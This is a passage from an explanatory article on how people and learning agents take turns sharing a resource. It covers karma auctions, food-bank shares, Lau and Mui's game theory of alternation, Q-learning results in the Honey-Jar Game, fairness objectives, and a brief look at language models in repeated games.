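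*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) gives an example in which two drivers, A and B, reach a crossing with 9 points each. A is in a hurry and bids 6, while B is not and bids 2, so A goes first. Suppose the winner gives the points it bid to the other driver, and going first is worth 5 to a driver in a hurry and 1 to any other. A now has 3 points and B has 15. If they meet again when only B is in a hurry, and B bids 6 and A bids 2, B goes first and both have 9 points again. Each driver has then gone first once, while in a hurry, and gained a value of 5.

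Now suppose B pretends to be in a hurry at the first meeting and bids 8. It wins, but has only 1 point left while A has 17. At the second meeting B really is in a hurry, but A's bid of 2 wins. B ends with a value of 1 instead of 5.

Choosing a bid can be difficult because the best bid depends on what others will bid and how much an agent will need its points later. *To Spend or to Gain* (2025) studies how agents can learn to bid in repeated karma auctions. A known end date is another difficulty, because leftover points are then worthless and everyone has a reason to spend them in the last round. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* therefore recommends these schemes for frequent allocations with no foreseeable end.

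### The food-bank auction

Feeding America, a network of more than 200 food banks in the United States, has used an artificial currency called shares since 2005. The economist Canice Prendergast describes how food banks previously waited in a queue for donated food and now use shares to bid for truckloads every day. The system allocates about 300 million pounds of food a year.

Food banks that serve more people in need receive more shares. The network redistributes the shares that winning bidders spend among the food banks, also according to need. Unequal claims therefore affect how many shares a food bank can spend, while its bids show which food it wants.

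In the queue, a food bank could accept or refuse an offer, but it could not easily show that it needed one kind of food far more than another. With shares, a food bank with plenty of fresh produce can let others have the next truckload and save its shares to bid on cereal, so idle rounds earn credit here too. A food bank that exaggerates its needs uses up shares it could have spent on other food.

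## Testing whether people and learning agents take turns without a planner

Food banks in the Feeding America network can take turns because a central system keeps their accounts and decides who wins. People who share a fishing ground, or programs that compete for the same channel, may have no such system, so their turn-taking depends on agents sometimes giving way instead of competing. Game theory shows when giving way is in an agent's own interest, and experiments show how often agents do it.

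### When alternation is in both players' interest

Lau and Mui (2011), in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, study two players who meet in every round of an endless game and cannot communicate. Each player chooses either Tough, which means trying to take the resource, or Soft, which means giving way. The table shows what a player receives:

| | Other player is Tough | Other player is Soft |
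|---|---|---|
| Player is Tough | t | h |
| Player is Soft | l | s |

When the players choose differently, one gets a good turn worth h and the other a bad turn worth l, with h greater than l. Lau and Mui also assume that h + l is greater than both 2t and 2s, so the players' combined reward is highest when they choose differently. Each player values a reward in the next round at δ times the same reward now, where δ is between 0 and 1.

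Alternation is an *equilibrium* if neither player can gain by departing from it while the other keeps alternating. Neither has a reason to refuse a good turn, so we only need to check whether a player will accept a bad one. If t is at most l, competing on a bad turn gains nothing even in the current round, so alternation is an equilibrium however little the players care about the future.

If t is greater than l, a player can gain t − l now by refusing to give way. Suppose that both players are Tough forever after such a refusal. A player who gives way receives l, h, l, h and so on, while a player who refuses receives t in every round. Giving way is better if

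(l + δh) / (1 − δ²) > t / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ > (t − l) / (h − t).

A player who gives way loses t − l in this round and gains h − t in the next, so the player must value the next round enough. Lau and Mui give an example with h = 6, s = 2.3, t = 2 and l = −1, for which the threshold for δ is 3/4. With δ = 0.7, two rounds of alternation are worth −1 + 0.7 × 6 = 3.2 to the player whose bad turn it is, and two rounds of conflict are worth 2 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.4, so the player refuses. With δ = 0.8, the values are 3.8 and 3.6, and the player gives way.

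In a simple version of the Honey-Jar Game, two agents each decide once per round whether to go for the prize. A sole winner gets 100 and agents otherwise get 0, so h is 100 and t, l and s are all 0. Lau and Mui (2003), *Achieving Intertemporal Efficiency and Symmetry through Intratemporal Asymmetry*, covers this borderline case of t = l and shows that alternation is an equilibrium for every δ.

But a permanent monopoly is also an equilibrium here. If A always competes, B gets nothing whether it competes or not, so neither can gain by changing. The theory shows that turn-taking can last once it starts, but not that agents will start taking turns.

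Larger groups need some patience, because a tie that leaves somebody out pays a little. With three agents, an agent that joins the rightful winner gets 33 instead of 0. Suppose that everyone competes forever after such a breach, so nobody earns anything again. The agent that has just won has the longest wait and so the strongest temptation. It will wait if

100δ² / (1 − δ³) > 100/3,

which requires δ to be above about 0.53. The same calculation for ten agents, who get 10 each in a tie, gives about 0.77. Even a large group could therefore sustain a rotation if its members gave later rounds reasonable weight.

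### Why identical players struggle to start

Two players who follow the same fixed rule make the same choice in the first round. That leaves them in identical positions, so they keep choosing alike and never begin to alternate. Their interests also conflict, since each wants the first good turn.

Random choices can separate them. In the strategy that Lau and Mui study, each player is Tough with probability p until the two choose differently. From then on, each copies what the other did in the previous round, which produces alternation. If anybody deviates, both go back to choosing at random. The players choose differently with probability 2p(1 − p) in each round, so they need an average of

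1 / (2p(1 − p))

rounds, which is never less than two.

In equilibrium, p has to make the other player indifferent between Tough and Soft. For the two-player Honey-Jar payoffs, Lau and Mui's general formula reduces to δp² + p − 1 = 0. With δ = 0.9, p is 0.64 and the players need 2.2 rounds on average. With δ = 0.5, p is 0.73 and they need 2.5.

A bigger gap between good and bad turns usually makes players more aggressive and delays the start of turn-taking. Lau and Mui consider games of chicken in which two Tough players get 10 each, two Soft players get 90 each, and the good and bad turns add up to 200. With δ = 0.6, their formula shows that turn-taking takes an average of 2.20 rounds to start when the good turn is worth twice the bad one, 2.00 when it is worth four times as much, and 2.03 when it is worth nine times as much. The start is slowest in the first case because both players often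 play Soft at the same time.

Under strict alternation, the player who wins the first good turn has future rewards worth (h − l)/(1 + δ) more than the other player's, or about half of h − l when δ is close to 1. Lau and Mui discuss a rule by Bhaskar that reduces this advantage by giving good turns to whoever has received less discounted value so far, much like the agreed duel that leads to the Thue–Morse order. They find that the rule would improve efficiency only modestly and that people in experiments usually just alternate.

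Ten agents could start a rotation in a similar way if they all followed the same rule and could see who won. While m agents have not yet won, each of them competes with probability 1/m, and the agents that have already won stand aside. Once all ten have won, they repeat the order of their first wins. Setting up this order takes about 23 rounds on average. The task is therefore hard only for agents that have to discover the rule.

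### What people do

Pairs of people often manage to take turns. In 1992, Prisbrey tested a repeated game in which t was greater than l, so a player could gain in the current round by refusing a bad turn. According to Lau and Mui, 21 of the 24 pairs began alternating within five rounds and continued to do so.

Helbing and colleagues (2005) found turn-taking in an experiment where participants repeatedly chose a traffic route. Lau and Mui compare this study with Prisbrey's and with a public-good experiment by Bornstein and colleagues. In all three, players commonly failed to coordinate at first and alternated later. In games with two players and two choices each, players usually switched after every round instead of holding the good position for longer.

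Hawkins and Goldstone (2016) studied whether seeing what the other player is about to do helps. In their game, the Battle of the Exes, two players choose between a better and a worse option and get nothing if they choose the same one. In an example with rewards of 3 and 2, t and s are 0 and l is 2, so alternation is an equilibrium for any δ. In one version, both players choose at the same moment. In the other, they move towards their destinations and can watch each other approach. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that turn-taking was substantially more common in the moving version, where some pairs came close to perfect alternation. A player who sees the other heading for the better option can still turn away, so the two can avoid a collision without relying on luck.

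People also take turns when it is not the best use of the resource. In an experiment by Kaplan and Ruffle, each player privately knew how much entering a market was worth to them that round. Many pairs took turns entering, which avoided clashes but sometimes meant that the player with less to gain entered.

Most of this evidence concerns pairs, where knowing who went last is enough to know who goes next. Larger groups outside the laboratory often have help coordinating turns. For example, fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, draw lots for fishing spots before rotating between them.

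### Learning agents in the Honey-Jar Game

The Honey-Jar Game tests whether groups of two to ten learning programs learn to take turns on their own. Papadopoulos (2020) proposed it under another name in a master's thesis, *Study of Turn-Taking Coordination for n-agents*. The main results come from the two 2026 papers that supplied the ALT and RP scores.

Each agent starts two moves away from the prize. At every step, all agents see everyone's position and decide at the same time whether to move forward or stay. The round ends when somebody arrives, or after 100 steps if nobody does. A sole winner gets 100. In the main version, if several agents, but not all, arrive together, each of them gets 100/n.

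The agents learn by *tabular Q-learning*. Each keeps a table with an estimate Q(x, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state x. When the action leads to a reward r and a new state x′, the agent updates its estimate:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + 0.3 · [r + 0.999 · max Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. At the start, agents choose at random 90% of the time. This falls to 0.4% over the first three quarters of training, and otherwise they take the action with the highest estimate. They cannot communicate. Training lasts 1,000 rounds for two agents, 4,721 for three and 385,281 for ten.

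Papadopoulos and colleagues compare the results with agents that move or stay with equal probability. Such an agent arrives exactly at step t if its second move happens then, which has probability (t − 1)/2ᵗ. It has still not arrived after step t if it has moved at most once, which has probability (t + 1)/2ᵗ. The probability that exactly k of n agents arrive first, all at the same step, is therefore

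P(k) = C(n, k) · Σ [(t − 1)/2ᵗ]ᵏ · [(t + 1)/2ᵗ]ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of n and the sum covers t = 2, 3, 4 and so on. Setting k = 1 gives the chances of a sole winner used earlier to explain the RP of random play. In 10,000 simulated rounds per setting, the frequencies differed from the formula by at most 0.010.

The table shows the main results from Papadopoulos and colleagues for agents that see only the current positions. CALT is the alternation score that equals 1 for perfect turn-taking.

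| Agents | Reward fairness, learned | Reward fairness, random | CALT, learned | CALT, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.490 | 0.972 | 0.315 | 0.486 |
| 3 | 0.921 | 0.972 | 0.134 | 0.359 |
| 5 | 0.963 | 0.954 | 0.059 | 0.243 |
| 8 | 0.993 | 0.893 | 0.025 | 0.147 |
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.913 | 0.016 | 0.111 |

Learning agents scored below chance on CALT at every group size, although reward fairness stayed above 0.92 with three or more agents. The scores cover the whole training run, so they mix early experimentation with later learned behavior. In the training curves for agents with memory, CALT rose during early exploration, then fell below chance as the agents began to rely on what they had learned.

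These reward fairness figures seem to be the lowest reward divided by the highest. The conflicting definition, the mean reward divided by the highest, cannot give a value below 0.5 with two agents, but the value in the two-agent row is 0.490.

Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the two-agent result as a monopoly in which one agent always wins. But if reward fairness is the lowest reward divided by the highest, the averages imply that one agent won about 45% of all rounds and the other 22%. These shares also give the reported RP of 0.606, whereas a complete monopoly would give an RP of almost 0. Any monopoly must therefore have formed only partway through training.

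The gap between learned and random play narrows in larger groups because both scores approach zero. Papadopoulos and colleagues say it narrows because random play comes closer to perfect alternation as groups grow, but in their table the RP of random play falls from 0.755 with two agents to 0.187 with ten.

### Explaining the failure

Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest four reasons why the agents failed. An agent that gives way is rewarded only several rounds later, and simple Q-learning does not connect the reward to giving way. All agents also learn at once, so each faces opponents whose behaviour keeps changing. They have no way to signal whose turn it is. Finally, the agents interfere with one another because each pursues its own reward.

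The first explanation fits the theory well. A discount factor of 0.999 should make agents patient enough for a rotation of ten, which needs only about 0.77. But standard Q-learning counts no rewards after an episode ends, and each round here is a separate episode. Unless an agent carries value over from one round to the next, its effective δ between rounds is 0, so joining a tie that gives some reward is always better than waiting and getting none.

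The agents in the table also lack the memory they would need to take turns. They see only positions, and every round starts from the same positions, so if their policies are fixed and not random, every round must end the same way. Papadopoulos and colleagues write that these agents could represent a round-robin policy, but only by repeatedly changing their policies between rounds.

A second type of agent also sees who won alone in the previous round. That is enough to follow a fixed rotation of any size, since B can go after A, C after B and so on. Agents need a longer memory only to work out the order, although Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that one round of memory is too short for larger groups. These agents are therefore a fairer test than the first type, but their CALT was also well below chance, at 0.142 with three agents and 0.048 with ten.

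A more powerful learner did not change the result. Papadopoulos and colleagues replaced the table with a *deep Q-network*, which estimates rewards with a neural network and learns repeatedly from stored experience. With three agents and the same 4,721 rounds, its CALT was 0.126, compared with 0.134 for the table and 0.359 for random play. But the agents in this test saw only positions, so the network had no more information than the table about whose turn it was.

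Letting tied agents split the full prize barely changed CALT with eight or ten agents and lowered it by about 10% with three. With two agents, CALT fell from 0.315 to 0.230 because each agent now received 50 from a tie instead of nothing.

Learning agents can take turns in other settings. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite work by Gasparrini and Sanchez-Fibla in which two Q-learners that weighted losses more heavily than equal gains learned to alternate in the moving version of the Battle of the Exes. The Honey-Jar result therefore applies to simple learners under particular rules and does not show that independent learning always prevents turn-taking.

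### Whether standard measures hide the failure

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that standard measures conceal the failure. Reward fairness does, since it is above 0.92 with three or more agents, but efficiency, another standard measure, was below chance at every group size in the same results. The last two columns of the next table show how often one agent won alone. For three or more learning agents, these shares are estimated from RP, using the formula that links RP to the frequency of sole wins.

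| Agents | Efficiency, learned | Efficiency, random | Sole winner, learned | Sole winner, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.666 | 0.818 | 67% | 82% |
| 3 | 0.517 | 0.866 | 23% | 68% |
| 5 | 0.457 | 0.727 | 9% | 48% |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.526 | 3% | 28% |
| 10 | 0.409 | 0.443 | 1.5% | 19% |

With three agents, efficiency fell from 0.866 to 0.517, a drop that is easy to see if the random baseline is also reported. The main problem was that the agents kept colliding. Their total rewards stayed nearly equal because they collided about equally often.

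We can check how much of the low CALT comes from collisions alone. With three agents, a sole winner in 23% of rounds and an efficiency of 0.517 imply two-way ties in about 44% of rounds. We assume that the remaining 34%, which gave no reward, were three-way ties. If outcomes occurred with these frequencies but chance decided which agents were involved each time, the expected CALT would be about 0.12, close to the observed 0.134. For AALT, the strictest of the three main alternation scores, the expected and observed values are both 0.112.

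The low scores with three agents are therefore not evidence that the order of wins was worse than random. Papadopoulos and colleagues say that the learned policies concentrate access more than chance does, but the three agents had similar numbers of sole wins. The agent with the fewest had 90% as many as the agent with the most when agents saw only positions, and 99% as many when they had memory.

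Efficiency is less informative in large groups. With ten agents it was 0.409, not far below the 0.443 of random play, although sole wins had almost disappeared. Efficiency stayed this high because a tie of k agents yields k × 10, so a nine-way collision counts as 90% efficient. If tied agents block one another, that figure is far too high. The share of rounds with a sole winner shows the failure clearly at every group size in the table, without any measure of turn order.

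In groups of ten, the agents with memory had an RP of 0.162, which implies a sole winner in about 17% of rounds. That is close to the 19% under random play, but their CALT was less than half the random value. Larger collisions or a less regular order of wins could explain the lower CALT, and telling these apart would require the full history of arrivals.

### Training agents to be fair

If agents that pursue only their own rewards fail to share, their designers can change what they pursue. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, give each agent i the objective of maximising

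log Vᵢ + α · Σ log Vⱼ,

where Vᵢ is the agent's own expected discounted reward, the sum covers all other agents j, and α sets how much it cares about them. Because of the logarithm, an extra unit of reward counts for more when it goes to an agent that has little.

They tested this in CleanUp, a simulated world where seven agents collect apples. The apples stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty, but an agent cannot collect apples while cleaning the river. When every agent maximised the sum of logarithms (α = 1), the group collected about 120 apples per 100-step episode, and the agents received similar amounts. When every agent maximised the group's plain total, the group collected only about 40. Two agents took the apples while the others cleaned or did nothing, and the Gini coefficient was near 0.8.

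The second group was trained to maximise the plain total, so its lower score shows that training failed, not that fairness and efficiency always go together. Xu and colleagues explain that each agent received credit for apples whether or not its own actions had helped, which made it hard to learn anything useful. In a separate comparison of α values, the group collected the most apples with α = 0.7 and the fewest with α = 1. Agents apparently learned best when their rewards depended partly on the others' results and partly on their own.

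We can learn little about turn-taking from these results, because they cover only each agent's total per episode. The objective also uses expected rewards, so it does not require fairness within an episode. If a coin flip decided which of two agents got everything in each episode, their expected rewards would still be equal.

*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) tests turn-taking more directly. In each round of its games, one agent leads and the others respond to its choice. A separate learning program, the *mediator*, picks the leader and tries to maximize the lowest total reward among the agents. It tracks what everyone has received so far, so it can reward a leader whose choices help the others by picking it again.

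Players who take turns leading can split the payoffs fairly but still earn less than they could. In one game, based on chicken, a leader can take 7 and leave 2 for the other player, or make a choice that gives both 6. Over four rounds, two players who alternate as leader finish with 18 each if they lead selfishly and 24 each if they lead considerately. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the corresponding totals are 2 and 6 each.

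After 200,000 training episodes, groups of two and four agents with the mediator reached the best possible minimum in chicken and came close to it in the prisoner's dilemma, doing better in both games than groups with fixed, alternating or elected leaders. To discipline the last leader, who has no future turns to lose, the mediator could also threaten to transfer rewards between agents at the end. The mediator leaves most decisions to the agents, but it is still a planner, so this system does not show turn-taking without one.

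### Language models

Language models are trained on a lot of text about turn-taking, so they do not have to discover the idea by trial and error, but they may still fail to apply it. *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes, where two players do best by choosing the same option but prefer different ones. Alternating between the options is an efficient and fair solution. GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a partner that alternated, but did better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's choice before making its own.

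This result is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is several generations behind the models of late 2026. It also concerns only two players, one of which followed a fixed pattern. A test closer to the Honey-Jar Game would have several copies of a current model compete for one prize, without telling them who should go first. Copies with identical instructions would have the same difficulty as Lau and Mui's identical players, unless random variation in their answers or a record of earlier rounds let them choose differently.
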